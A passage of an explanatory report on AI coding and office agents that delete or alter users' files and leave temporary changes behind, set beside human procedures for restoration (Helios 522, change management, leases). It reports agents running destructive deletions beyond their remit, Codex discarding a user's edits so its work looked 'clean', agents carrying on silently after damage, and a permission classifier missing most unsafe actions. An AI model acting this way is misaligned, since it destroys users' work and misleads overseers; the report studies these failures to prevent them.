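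A path check doesn't catch every harmful deletion, though. In one case that Zhong and colleagues list, Claude Code removed some working copies of a project that contained junctions (Windows links from one folder to another). It followed the links and deleted the user's profile folders. A check on the starting path would have passed, since the working copies were the right thing to remove. In another case, Claude Code's shell lost track of its current directory after the user interrupted it. The agent then ran `rm -rf *` at the top of the project instead of in a build folder, so everything it deleted was still inside the project.

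### The family photographs

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. According to Docker, this happened shortly after Cowork launched in January 2026.

Davidov told the story on X. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, citing his posts, reports that it then deleted more than 15,000 photographs. It deleted them through the terminal, which bypasses the Trash, so he could not drag them back out. Apple's support staff helped him restore them through iCloud Drive, which Docker says worked only because iCloud's 30-day retention period had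 not run out.

Futurism quotes a screenshot in which Claude wrote that its script ran `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty" folder. If that explanation is right, the loss came from a step in the reorganising and had little to do with the Office files Davidov had agreed to delete. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but this one identifies a specific command and suggests a simple safeguard, because `rmdir` would have failed on a non-empty folder. Zhong and colleagues list a similar case in which the user asked Claude Code to remove a directory only if it was empty, and it ran `rm -rf` on a non-empty one.

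Docker argues that a sandbox solves this kind of problem, since an agent can't delete a home directory that it can't reach. That is a good answer to the November and December cases but a poor one here, because Cowork already ran its commands inside a virtual machine that could reach only the folders the user had shared. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that an agent can still damage the contents of a shared folder.

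### Telling the agent's files from the user's

Neither agent appears to have had a reliable record of what it had made. In the November case, the agent correctly identified a directory it had created but referred to it by a name that the shell interpreted differently. Recording the full path, `/home/anna/shop/~`, when the directory was created would have removed the ambiguity. In the Cowork case, a list of the folders the agent had created would not have included the photographs. Without such a list, the agent had to guess from what the folder looked like.

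Other cases in the survey by Zhong and colleagues show how such guesses fail:

- A user asked GitHub Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.
- During a clean-up, Gemini CLI deleted a directory called `.git.bak`. The name looks like a leftover, but the directory was a backup that held the project's local history.
- Codex discarded a user's unrelated, unsaved changes so that its own contribution would look "clean".

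In the Codex case, the agent used `git restore`, which returns files to a version already saved in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. The user had edited files since that version, so it was older than the state in which the agent received the task. An agent trying to restore the starting state will treat the user's own edits as changes to remove if it assumes that state is the last saved version.

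### Why "clean up my stale branches" is ambiguous

A branch in Git is a separate line of work on a project, and developers often ask agents to delete old ones. The request "clean up my stale branches" leaves it unclear which branches to delete. "Stale" might mean that the work has been merged into the main version, or only that nobody has touched it for months. "My" might cover every branch the user created, or every branch whose name starts with the user's initials, which could include a colleague's. A branch can also exist both on the user's computer and on the team's shared server, and it is unclear whether the agent should delete both copies.

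*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind on Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Auto mode always allows reading, and it allows edits to files inside the project. It sends everything else, including shell commands, to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user authorised the action.

The test had four kinds of task: deleting old branches, deleting old stored files ("artifacts"), cancelling old computing jobs and restarting faulty services. For each, Ji and colleagues wrote 32 prompts by combining four levels of explicitness, four levels of breadth and two levels of risk, for 128 in all. The most explicit prompts are orders to cancel a named job, for example, while the vaguest are remarks that a job "could use attention". A fixed rule based on owner, ticket number and environment determined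 which items the agent was allowed to touch. Ji and colleagues ran the prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and examined all 253 actions that would have changed something.

| Task | Actions | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old artifacts | 88 | 84 | 78 (92.9%) |
| Delete old branches | 32 | 22 | 17 (77.3%) |
| Cancel old jobs | 89 | 32 | 17 (53.1%) |
| Restart services | 44 | 4 | 3 (75.0%) |
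| Total | 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) |

In tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Anthropic reports a much lower rate of 17%, but it measured real cases in which an agent overstepped by accident, whereas Ji's team deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones.

The number of unsafe actions is a better measure of the agent itself. In the two deletion tasks, 106 of 120 actions (88%) affected something outside the user's authorisation, compared with 36 of 133 (27%) in the other two tasks. These figures call for some caution, because one session can contribute many similar actions and a language model labelled them, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels. But the results for whole tasks also look bad. With no permission check, the agent safely finished 25.0% of the branch tasks and 21.9% of the artifact tasks.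 Auto mode left the first figure unchanged and lowered the second to 18.8%.

Auto mode missed so many artifact deletions partly because it exempts file edits. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited the file that listed the artifacts, which accounted for 49 of the 78 misses. The exemption can't explain the branch results, because the agent used only Git commands there and the classifier checked all of them. A more likely reason is that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so it has the name of the branch the agent is trying to delete but not the listing that shows whose branch it is.

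More explicit wording did not clearly help the classifier. It missed 80.8% of unsafe actions after the most explicit prompts and 87.8% after the vaguest, but its lowest miss rate, 72.7%, came at the second level. Users therefore can't rely on auto mode to catch a mistake just because they phrased the request more carefully.

### The survey of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated 2024 to 2026 and covering 13 agent frameworks (the programs that run a model's commands). Most came from bug trackers, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Of the reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed damage, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

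Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletion and 17% the exposure of secrets. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. The damage could not be fully reversed in 40% of the cases where recoverability was known.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

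| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| Wrong action, such as pursuing the wrong goal or widening the task | 130 |
| Broken instruction | 56 |
| Instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| **Framework** | **226** |
| Missing, badly set or evaded access rules | 204 |
| Failed sandbox, or no record of changes | 60 |
| **User** | **105** |
| Automatic or habitual approval | 80 |
| Approval of a command whose effect was unclear | 31 |

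Fifty of the wrong actions came from a model widening the task it was given. In 22 reports, nobody could audit or reverse the changes because no record of them existed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, partly to provide such a record.

The survey has no category for clean-up, so it doesn't count how often clean-up goes wrong. Judging by the one-line descriptions, at least eight reports involve a clean-up that destroyed something, and at least four involve something left behind. Those last four all come from the agent's framework rather than from a decision by the model. In one, the coding agent Cline renames a project's `.git` directory while it works and doesn't restore the name if interrupted, so the project appears to have lost its history. In another, the Codex sandbox on Windows adds a rule that blocks writing to the project's folders, and the user has to remove the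 rule by hand.

People notice at once when their home directory disappears, and they post about it, while someone whose agent left debug mode on last month may never find out. The count of eight against four therefore doesn't mean that clean-up is the bigger danger.

### Whether agents should leave things alone

These accidents give some support to the simple rule that an agent should not clean up unless the user asks, because people can delete a leftover folder later but can't recover a deleted photograph that has no backup.

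However, the rule would have prevented few of these accidents. Davidov had asked for a tidier desktop, the user in December for a cleaner project, and the Copilot user had asked the agent to delete its own files. The rule also works only if the user knows there is something to clean up, and agents often don't report it.

A better rule would depend on what the agent proposes to remove. Let *p* be the chance that the clean-up removes something the user needs, whether through a wrong guess or a badly written command. Let *D* be the cost if that happens, and *E* the expected cost of leaving a real leftover in place. Cleaning up has an expected cost of *pD*, and leaving things alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*. Cleaning up is therefore the better choice when

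*p* < *E* / (*D* + *E*)

In one invented example, leaving a stray folder in place wastes one minute of its owner's time, but deleting the wrong folder destroys 100 hours of work. The agent should then delete the folder only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 6,001. In another invented example, leaving an unneeded administrator role in place might carry an expected loss of eight hours, while withdrawing a role the service needs takes one hour to repair. The agent should then withdraw the role unless the chance of a mistake is above 89%.

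So the case for restraint is strong for files but much weaker for the permissions, ports and debug settings that make up most dangerous leftover changes, because an agent can usually switch a setting back if changing it was a mistake. The agent can also lower *D* for files by moving them to the Trash instead of using `rm`.

Asking the user first is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. It also says that office workers shouldn't have to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp`. A prompt that listed the exact files and marked those the agent had created would be easier to answer, but to write it the agent needs a record of what it created.

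Clean-up must also preserve logs and other evidence of what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues point out that a conventional rollback to an earlier snapshot erases this evidence.

Cowork now offers a folder mode in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. That would have protected the photographs from `rm -rf`. It would also force the agent to leave behind every temporary file it created there.

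## Helios Airways Flight 522, a test setting left in place

People also leave temporary changes in place, and one such change probably led to a plane crash. On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 flown by the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca for Prague via Athens. A switch that controls cabin pressure was in the wrong position, most likely because a ground engineer had moved it for a test that morning and not moved it back. The cabin never pressurised properly, and the pilots passed out. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and hit a hillside. All 121 people on board died.

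### The selector and the leak check

At cruising altitude the outside air is too thin to keep people conscious, so an airliner pumps air into the cabin and controls how fast it escapes. Most of the air leaves through an outflow valve towards the tail. Pilots choose how the valve is controlled with a mode selector on the panel above them. On AUTO, a computer adjusts the valve throughout the flight, and on ALTN, a second computer does. On MAN (manual), the valve stays where it is unless the pilots move it with a separate toggle switch. They normally use manual only as a backup.

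The crew of the previous flight had reported a frozen seal and loud bangs at a rear door. An engineer inspected the door and pumped air into the parked aircraft to look for leaks. The outflow valve is normally open on the ground, so the test procedure requires the manual setting, which lets the engineer close it. He found no leaks and released the aircraft for its next flight. In this report's terms, the checked door was the requested result and the manual setting was a temporary change.

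The procedure in Boeing's maintenance manual ended with a step headed "Put the Airplane Back to its Initial Condition", which listed three items: the system that feeds the speed and height instruments, a cooling valve and the switches for the cooling fans. It did not list the mode selector, although an earlier step required the engineer to move it. An engineer could complete every listed item and still leave the selector on manual. Greek investigators called the instruction vague, and Boeing added the missing step within seven weeks of the crash.

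### Who left the selector on manual

The engineer said that he turned the selector back to AUTO as the last of the pressure left the cabin, but the investigators concluded that he had not. A memory chip from the wreckage showed that the system was on manual during the climb. The pilots had no known reason to choose that setting, and there was no sign that either of them had used the toggle switch, as pilots must when the system is on manual. No one is known to have moved the selector after the leak check. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, and the investigators could not rule out that a pilot moved the selector while preparing for the flight.

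The valve's position also counts against the engineer's account. It was only about 12% open throughout the climb, which fits a valve that someone had partly opened to let the test pressure out. If the engineer had restored AUTO, the valve should have opened fully on the ground, and a pilot who later switched to manual would have left it fully open.

The investigators had other doubts about his account. He reported reaching a pressure that the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, which he was using, could not have produced by itself. His log entry recorded the pressure test but not the change of setting. He did not return to brief the pilots, and they had no written notice that anyone had touched the selector.

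Even so, the investigators named the engineer's failure to reset the selector only as a contributing factor. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the three "direct" and four "latent" causes they found, and the first direct cause is the pilots' failure to notice the selector. The investigators also reasoned that the engineer's failure was not a formal omission, since the manual did not specifically require resetting the selector.

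### Three checks that missed it

The pilots should have caught the setting during their preparations, again when they read the checklist before starting the engines, and a third time after take-off. A green light marked MANUAL was on throughout. The investigators believed it was bright enough to see, but green does not normally signal a problem in a cockpit.

The first check is a routine of 40 to 80 actions, which the first officer performs from memory. The investigators described how a pilot who has checked the selector hundreds of times, and almost always found it on AUTO, can look at it and see AUTO even when it is on another setting.

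The checklist before engine start was meant to catch such mistakes, but it combined air conditioning and pressurisation in a single item. The last word of the expected answer, "SET", covered eight separate actions on the pressurisation panel. Many pilots told the investigators informally that they gave this answer after checking only the cruising and landing altitudes. The check after take-off came while the pilots were also raising the landing gear and talking to air traffic control. The first officer's training record included several comments about trouble with checklists.

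The three checks gave less protection than independent checks would have, because the same two people made all three with the same expectation. If each check had a one-in-ten chance of missing a wrong setting, three independent checks would all miss it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a crew that missed the setting once was likely to miss it again, so the chance of missing it all three times was higher than that.

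In earlier incident reports, the investigators found nine flights that had taken off with the selector accidentally on manual. The reporting pilots attributed three of these to maintenance staff who had not turned it back. In another, somebody had left it on manual after demonstrating an evacuation to a fire department.

### How the cabin failed to pressurise

Engineers express cabin pressure as a "cabin altitude", the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure. On AUTO, the cabin altitude of this aircraft should not exceed about 8,000 feet. With the valve stuck partly open, the cabin altitude rose almost as fast as the aircraft climbed.

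| Aircraft altitude | Cabin altitude | Events at about this point |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 ft | 10,000 ft | A warning horn sounds |
| 16,650 ft | 13,500 ft | The captain is on the radio to the airline |
| 18,200 ft | 14,700 ft | Oxygen masks drop in the passenger cabin |
| 34,000 ft | About 24,000 ft (estimate) | The aircraft levels off, and the pilots no longer answer calls |

The horn sounded about five minutes after take-off. The pilots should have put on oxygen masks and stopped climbing, but the same horn also warns, on the ground, that an aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and pilots hear it far more often with that meaning. The captain reported a take-off warning to the airline, along with a fault in the equipment cooling. The thin air had probably set off the cooling lights too, by reducing the airflow the fans could produce.

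The engineer who had done the leak check said he then asked over the radio whether the pressurisation panel was on AUTO. The captain replied by asking where the cooling circuit breakers were. Nobody recorded the conversation. The engineer described his question about the panel in a statement to the police five days later, but the investigators' summary of the statement he wrote on the day of the crash does not include it.

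The pilots made their last radio contact 13 minutes after take-off. They may already have been losing the ability to work out the problem, because lack of oxygen slows thought and impairs judgement, often before the person notices anything wrong. More than two hours later, a flight attendant with a commercial pilot's licence entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat, about a minute before the left engine ran out of fuel.

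In December 2005, the investigators flew another 737 along the same route with the selector on manual and the valve at nearly the same angle. At 10,000 feet, they turned the selector to AUTO and the cabin pressure recovered, so the setting was easy to reverse for anyone who knew about it.

### Why people forget the last step

A post-completion error is forgetting a step that remains after the main goal is achieved. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) gives the everyday examples of leaving your change in a vending machine and leaving the original in a photocopier. The person knows about the step and usually remembers it.

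Byrne and Bovair (1997) proposed an explanation based on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently using. Pursuing a goal keeps its steps active in memory. Once the person reaches the goal, this stops, and any remaining step begins to fade. The person is more likely to forget the step before acting on it if other things are competing for the same memory.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Byrne and Bovair in which participants played a computer game about destroying enemy ships. The fixed procedure required them to switch on a tracker before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. Some also had to remember letters while they played. Byrne and Bovair measured participants' working memory capacity and divided them into high and low groups. People with high capacity and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the tracker about 15% of the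 time, while people with low capacity who also had to remember letters forgot about 75% of the time. Those two groups differed in both capacity and memory load, so the letters alone don't explain the gap.

Li and colleagues tested interruptions instead. Their participants ran a simulated doughnut machine through five stages, read a report of how many doughnuts they had made, and then had to clean the machine before collecting the next order from another computer. In some rounds, the screen switched to mental arithmetic for 75 seconds. The 31 people whose results counted each did 11 rounds: four with an interruption just before cleaning, four with one earlier, and three with none.

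The table compares forgetting to clean with going to the wrong stage of the procedure. For the second mistake, "just before" means just before the stage in question.

| Interruption | Forgot to clean | Went to the wrong stage |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Earlier | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| None | 8.6% | 0.6% |

An interruption just before a step raised both error rates by about 21 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that each step reminds people of the next, and that an interruption breaks this link. The final step stands out in the bottom row because people forgot it fairly often even without an interruption. The comparison is rough, since forgetting a step and choosing the wrong one are different mistakes. The doughnut machine also flashed a signal for the next order at the final step, which gave people something else to do.

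In a second experiment, 34 other people had to clean the machine in only a third of the rounds, and they saw a message saying so at the start of each of those rounds. They forgot to clean it in 27% of them, compared with 16% of all rounds in the first experiment. Restoring a temporary setting is also usually needed on only some jobs.

The leak check has the same structure, since the engineer had his answer about the door before he needed to turn the selector back. If he forgot to turn it back, that could have been a post-completion error. But he could also have followed the manual's incomplete list exactly and forgotten nothing. The pilots made a different kind of mistake, because they had not yet reached their goal and probably looked at the panel without taking in what it showed.

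### Putting the restoration before the goal

Trying harder doesn't seem to solve the problem. Li and colleagues report that Byrne and Davis (2006) tried praise, criticism and retraining on players of the same tracker game, and none worked better than practice alone. When Byrne and Davis changed the game so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could finish, the error disappeared.

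Cash machines use the same remedy. A customer who receives the money first has what they came for and may leave without the card. Many machines therefore hold the money until the customer takes the card. This works because the machine controls what the customer wants.

Sometimes a temporary change has to stay in place until the last moment, but a well-timed reminder to undo it can still help. In another experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Chung and Byrne (2008) found that a visual cue just before the final step eliminated the error, whereas a fixed cue shown earlier had no reliable effect.

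The red "remove before flight" streamers that ground crews attach to the pins and covers on a parked aircraft are a reminder of this sort. The streamer stays with the cover, so anyone walking round the aircraft can see it, even if they don't know who fitted it. On 2 October 1996, Aeroperú Flight 603 took off from Lima with its static ports still covered by tape that maintenance staff had applied to clean the aircraft. Static ports are the small openings through which the instruments sense air pressure. The pilots had false readings of height and speed, and the Boeing 757 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 70 people on board.

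The Helios engineer could not have restored AUTO before the leak check, because the check depended on the manual setting. But the procedure could have required him to record the selector's position before he signed the aircraft off. His goal would then have been to release the aircraft, and restoring AUTO would have been a step toward it.

The web-service agent from the first section could work in a similar order. It needs debug mode to find the bug, but not to check the repair. It could correct the query, turn off debug mode, remove the administrator role from the service account, and only then run the tests that show whether the task is finished. If the service does need the role, the tests will fail while the agent is still working and can restore the role.

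Asking for this order in the prompt would be a weaker safeguard than the cash machine's, which physically keeps the money until the customer takes the card. An agent that can run the tests at any time may see them pass before it restores the setting, and stop there. For the full benefit, the program that runs the agent would have to accept only a test result obtained after the setting is restored.

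### Whether the comparison holds for agents

As in the leak check, an agent's repair often succeeds before the last step of the task is done. The *InfraBench* results described earlier fit this pattern. Agents did far worse on clean-up than on repairs, although the two sets of checks also differed in other ways.

The experiments on people are not evidence about how a language model works. A person's intention to switch off the tracker fades within seconds or minutes, while a model's record that it turned on debug mode stays in its context word for word until the program removes it. The model may still fail to use that record. If agents also miss the last step, the cause may instead be the goal-only tests discussed in the first section.

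The human results do suggest experiments, which a researcher could run on the web-service task:

| What to vary | Result in people | Test with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | No errors when the step came before the goal | Require debug mode to be off before the final test, or only after it |
| Timing of a reminder | A late cue worked and an early one did not | Put the reminder in the first prompt, or show it when the agent is about to write its closing message |
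| Timing of an interruption | 29.8% forgot after a late one, 8.9% after an early one | Add an unrelated request just after the tests pass, or near the start |
| Extra memory load | More errors when it was combined with low capacity | Make the agent keep track of unrelated facts during the repair |

The runs should again be too short for the program to summarise the context, and the versions should contain about the same amount of text. If agents leave debug mode on more often when restoration comes after the final test, even though the record is still in their context, they are probably treating success as the end of the job. If an interruption does equal harm at either point, the extra material in the context is the more likely cause, and the explanation used for humans, that an interruption breaks the link between steps, would not fit.

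Agents may well respond differently from people to early reminders. In Li's 2026 study of repeated actions, a sentence in the original prompt helped agents avoid duplicates, whereas Chung and Byrne found that an early cue did not reliably help people.

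## Rules and timers that make operators restore a system

Organisations that run important systems make restoration part of the procedure for any change, and they set some changes to expire unless someone acts to keep them. Both measures are meant to avoid relying on an engineer to remember to restore the system.

### What a change request contains

IT departments call their procedure change management. Somebody who wants to alter a live system files a request, and another person approves it. The request sets a time window for the work and includes a back-out plan, a list of steps for returning the system to its earlier state. Afterwards somebody checks the result, and a named person closes the request. If the engineer in the web-service example had filed one for the database port, it might have looked like this:

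| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Open the orders database's port to the internet, to find the cause of the errors |
| Approval | Head of the database team |
| Time window | Tuesday, 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Back-out plan | Delete the new firewall rule |
| Check afterwards | Try to connect from outside and confirm that the attempt fails |
| Person who closes it | The engineer on duty |

The head of the database team would probably have asked why the port had to be open to the whole internet when only the agent's machine needed it.

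NIST, the US standards agency, publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of rules that federal agencies must follow and many companies adopt. Its rule on configuration changes, CM-3, covers the "systematic proposal, justification, implementation, testing, review, and disposition of system changes", according to NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organisation must review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, record the decision, carry out the approved changes, keep the records for a set time and monitor the work.

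An organisation could meet all of these duties and still leave the port open, because none of them requires it to undo a temporary change, so the request itself has to include an end time.

Engineers normally use a back-out plan when a change goes wrong, so the plan doesn't ensure that a temporary change is removed after the work succeeds. If an agent adds a firewall rule to connect to a database and finds the bug, nobody has a reason to look at the plan, even though the rule still has to be deleted. For a temporary change, the engineer has to list the removal as part of the work, and whoever closes the request has to check that it was done. The system is then restored before the request is closed, just as a cash machine can return the card before it gives out the cash.

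A broken orders page is urgent, though, and many organisations let staff fix urgent faults first and do the paperwork later. These fixes therefore get the least scrutiny at the start, so having them expire automatically is more valuable.

### Accounts that expire, and access that somebody must end

NIST's rule AC-2(2) requires a system to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a period fixed in advance, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". Temporary accounts go through normal approval, while staff may create emergency accounts without it to respond to a crisis. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, such as a local login for use when the network is down, because they must still work in an emergency.

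Each organisation chooses how long temporary accounts last before removal. Tenable's *Removal of Temporary / Emergency Accounts* lists a check for Red Hat Linux that sets the limit at 72 hours, 216 times as long as a 20-minute job needs. Linux's built-in account expiry can't be much more precise because it stores a date without a time of day.

AC-2(2) would not have applied to the web-service agent's leftover role, because the agent gave the role to an existing service account, which has to keep working, rather than creating a new account. The closest rule is AC-2(7), which requires an organisation to revoke privileged access when the role is "no longer appropriate". That rule sets no time limit, so somebody has to notice that the role is no longer needed.

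Other rules also depend on someone noticing an event. NIST's rule on remote maintenance, MA-4, requires staff to end the session and its network connections when the work is complete. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires them to remove test accounts and test data before a system goes live, and to enable a supplier's remote-access account only while the supplier needs it.

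Withdrawing access may have no immediate effect if the system checks permissions only at login. After a Linux account expires, its user can't start new sessions, but a session already open continues. NIST therefore describes systems that revoke a privilege immediately, without waiting for the user to log out and back in.

### Temporary modifications in nuclear plants

Staff at nuclear plants sometimes have to run a wire around a component or disable an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls such a change a temporary modification if it is for a limited period. Its 2022 guide sets out a fuller procedure than most IT departments use:

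1. Staff assess the modification and get approval as they would for a permanent one.
2. They set a time limit.
3. They tag the equipment and any affected controls, and mark the change on drawings and in procedures.
4. They tell the shift workers about any precautions before the modification takes effect.
5. They report on all temporary modifications to the plant manager, typically every month.
6. If one lasts beyond its limit, they justify the delay and set a new limit.
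7. Designated staff remove it, check that the plant is back in its proper configuration and tell their colleagues.

In an urgent case, a manager can approve the modification verbally, and staff complete the normal process as soon as possible afterwards. If the plant needs the modification permanently, staff must put it through the procedure for permanent changes, so it can't become permanent just because nobody removed it.

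IAEA rules also require plants to keep temporary modifications "limited in time and number", because several small risks can add up. These risks can also make each other worse, as those from the web-service agent's two leftover changes do.

The tags would help with a problem that agents have after compaction, when a setting in a file looks like any other. An agent could put the equivalent of a tag next to the setting:

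```
# TEMPORARY until Tuesday 14:30, to trace the orders error.
# This line did not exist before. Delete it to restore.
DEBUG=true
```

An agent or engineer who opened the file later would know from the comment what to do, even if the first agent had lost its record. But the comment doesn't undo the change by itself, so somebody still has to open the file.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks that plants follow their procedures. Its *Plant Modifications* (2023) has inspectors review two to six modifications a year at most sites, counting temporary and permanent ones together. For temporary modifications, they check the tags and control-room drawings, and they may pick one that the plant recently removed to see whether staff restored and tested the equipment properly. A separate NRC procedure (2026) has inspectors look at recently installed temporary modifications when they examine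 a plant's safety systems. With so few samples, inspectors will miss most individual lapses, and the inspections probably help more by giving managers a reason to keep accurate records.

### Penetration testers and the duty to leave no trace

Penetration testers break into a company's systems at its request to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their job is the closest of these to an agent's, because they work briefly inside someone else's system and create accounts and change settings that the client has no use for.

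*Post Exploitation*, part of the voluntary Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), requires penetration testers to document every modification and return settings to "their original positions if possible" once a modification has served its purpose. At the end, they must remove the scripts, temporary files, backdoors and user accounts they added. They must also give the client a list of all their changes, clearly marking any they could not reverse, so that the client can check the work.

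Two further rules for testers would suit agents well. Testers may not clear or alter logs without specific authorisation, so clean-up can't destroy the evidence of what they did. They also need written consent before installing any means of access whose removal might cause downtime, so they have to think about removal before they install it.

Manning's *Post-engagement cleanup*, a chapter of a penetration testing textbook, describes cleaning up after a test as "etiquette", but the client can also check that it was done. The Center for Internet Security's *20.8*, from an older version of its rules, covers test accounts and draws on inventories from before and after the test. The client could compare them to find a forgotten account even if the tester had kept no notes.

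Comparing the inventories from before and after the work is simpler for a penetration tester than for an agent, because the tester's client wants a report and no lasting changes to the system. Almost any difference is therefore suspect unless the client's own staff made it. In the web-service example, the agent's comparison would also list the corrected query, and a person or program would have to recognise it as the requested result and keep it.

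### Imperva's test snapshot

Imperva sells a service that filters attacks on its customers' websites. In 2017, while moving its user database to Amazon's cloud, AWS, it made a copy for testing. *Security Incident Update*, by Imperva's chief technology officer, Kunal Anand, gives the company's account of how an intruder stole that copy.

The copy was a snapshot from 15 September 2017. Imperva had also created an internal server that held an administrative key to the company's AWS account and was reachable from the internet. Anand doesn't specify whether that exposure was intentional. An intruder broke into the server, took the key and used it in October 2018 to reach the 13-month-old snapshot. Imperva learned of the theft only on 20 August 2019, when someone asking for a reward sent the company some of its data.

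The snapshot contained email addresses, hashed passwords and, for some customers, API keys and the private keys for their websites' certificates. After Imperva's warning, customers changed more than 13,000 passwords, replaced over 13,500 certificates and regenerated over 1,400 API keys.

Anand doesn't say when the testing finished, but after 13 months the snapshot was probably no longer needed. The server was probably a leftover too. During the investigation, Imperva shut it down "plus other unused and experimental instances", after saving their logs. The company has since introduced a process for shutting down unused servers.

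Deleting the snapshot after the tests would have prevented this theft, but the intruder would still have had an administrative key and might have found something else to steal. Shutting down the server before the break-in would have done more. Each item was useful when Imperva created it, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking later whether it was still needed.

### Ten minutes with "commit confirmed"

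Network engineers have a particular reason to want changes that undo themselves, because one wrong line can cut off their own connection to a distant router and leave them unable to enter the fix. Kumari (2022), in *junos config commit question*, quotes Jon Lewis, who recalled a coworker deleting the settings for every network interface on a device. Another coworker had to restore it through a separate console connection.

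Routers made by Juniper have a command for this, `commit confirmed`. Engineers edit a draft of the configuration, which has no effect until they commit it. An ordinary `commit` activates the draft for good, while `commit confirmed` activates it for ten minutes. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes the steps, which might go as follows for an engineer who is changing a firewall rule:

| Time | If the change works | If the change cuts her off |
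|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | She enters `commit confirmed`. The router checks the draft for syntax errors, saves the old configuration, activates the new one and announces a rollback in 10 minutes. | The router does the same, and her connection freezes. |
| 14:01 | She opens a second connection and tests the rule. | She can't reconnect. |
| 14:07 | She enters `show system commit`, and the router shows that the rollback is 3 minutes away. | She waits. |
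| 14:08 | She enters `commit`, and the new configuration stays. | She waits. |
| 14:10 | Nothing happens. | The router restores the old configuration and notifies everyone logged in. She can connect again. |

She could also have set a different limit by adding a number of minutes to the command. Limits vary by manufacturer, and IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback* gives a default of five minutes for a similar feature.

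The `commit confirmed` command undoes a change unless the engineer confirms it within a time limit. An engineer who forgets to confirm therefore loses a good change, whereas an ordinary commit would leave a forgotten temporary change in place. Warren Kumari, a network engineer, sets the limit to five minutes and starts an egg timer next to his keyboard to beep after three. Without the egg timer, he writes, he will forget and the router will discard his work. The router beeps after it has done so, but he would prefer a beep a minute earlier. The mistake is easy to fix, because the command `rollback 1` brings the lost changes back, as DeLong (2022) replied in *junos config commit question*.

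Juniper intended `commit confirmed` for changes that the engineer hopes to keep. She can also use it to open a port temporarily, by committing the change with `commit confirmed 20` and deliberately not confirming it, so that the device reverts it after 20 minutes.

A timed rollback has two weaknesses. A commit covers the whole configuration, so the router can't keep one line and discard another when the time runs out. If an agent corrected a route and opened a port in the same commit, it would have to keep both changes or lose both. Engineers who share a draft configuration also commit each other's edits, so a rollback can remove a colleague's work.

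It is also easy to confirm a change by accident. According to Juniper, `commit check` confirms the change just as `commit` does, although it is ordinarily used to look for syntax errors. An agent that ran it as a routine precaution would make its temporary port permanent. Software can use the feature too. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same ten-minute rollback for programs that configure routers automatically.

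### Leases

In computer science, a lease is a right that ends unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as "a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property" for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server, to make sure nobody uses an outdated copy.

For example, a workstation might fetch a program from the server and get a ten-second lease on it. During the lease, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can run its copy without checking with the server. After the lease expires, the workstation must renew it before using the copy again. If somebody tries to install a new version of the program during the lease, the server requests approval from every leaseholder before changing the file.

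If a workstation holding a lease has crashed and can't reply, the server waits for the lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds, and then installs the new version without needing anything from the workstation. If the server itself crashes, it needs only a record of the longest lease it ever granted, and it waits that long before accepting changes. FreeBSD documentation describes a file system, NQNFS, whose leases last up to a minute, so there are no lease records to recover once a minute has passed since the last lease was issued.

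An agent's permission could work the same way. If an agent granted itself the administrator role under a lease, the role would end even if the program running the agent crashed or the agent lost its record of the grant. The role would also end if the agent still had the record but judged the role harmless to keep.

The cost of a lease is the work of renewing it. Gray and Cheriton calculated this cost from recorded file traffic in which a workstation read files at an average rate *R* of 0.864 times a second. With no lease, every read requires a check with the server. With a lease of *t* seconds, one check covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more, so the checks fall to a fraction

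1 / (1 + *Rt*)

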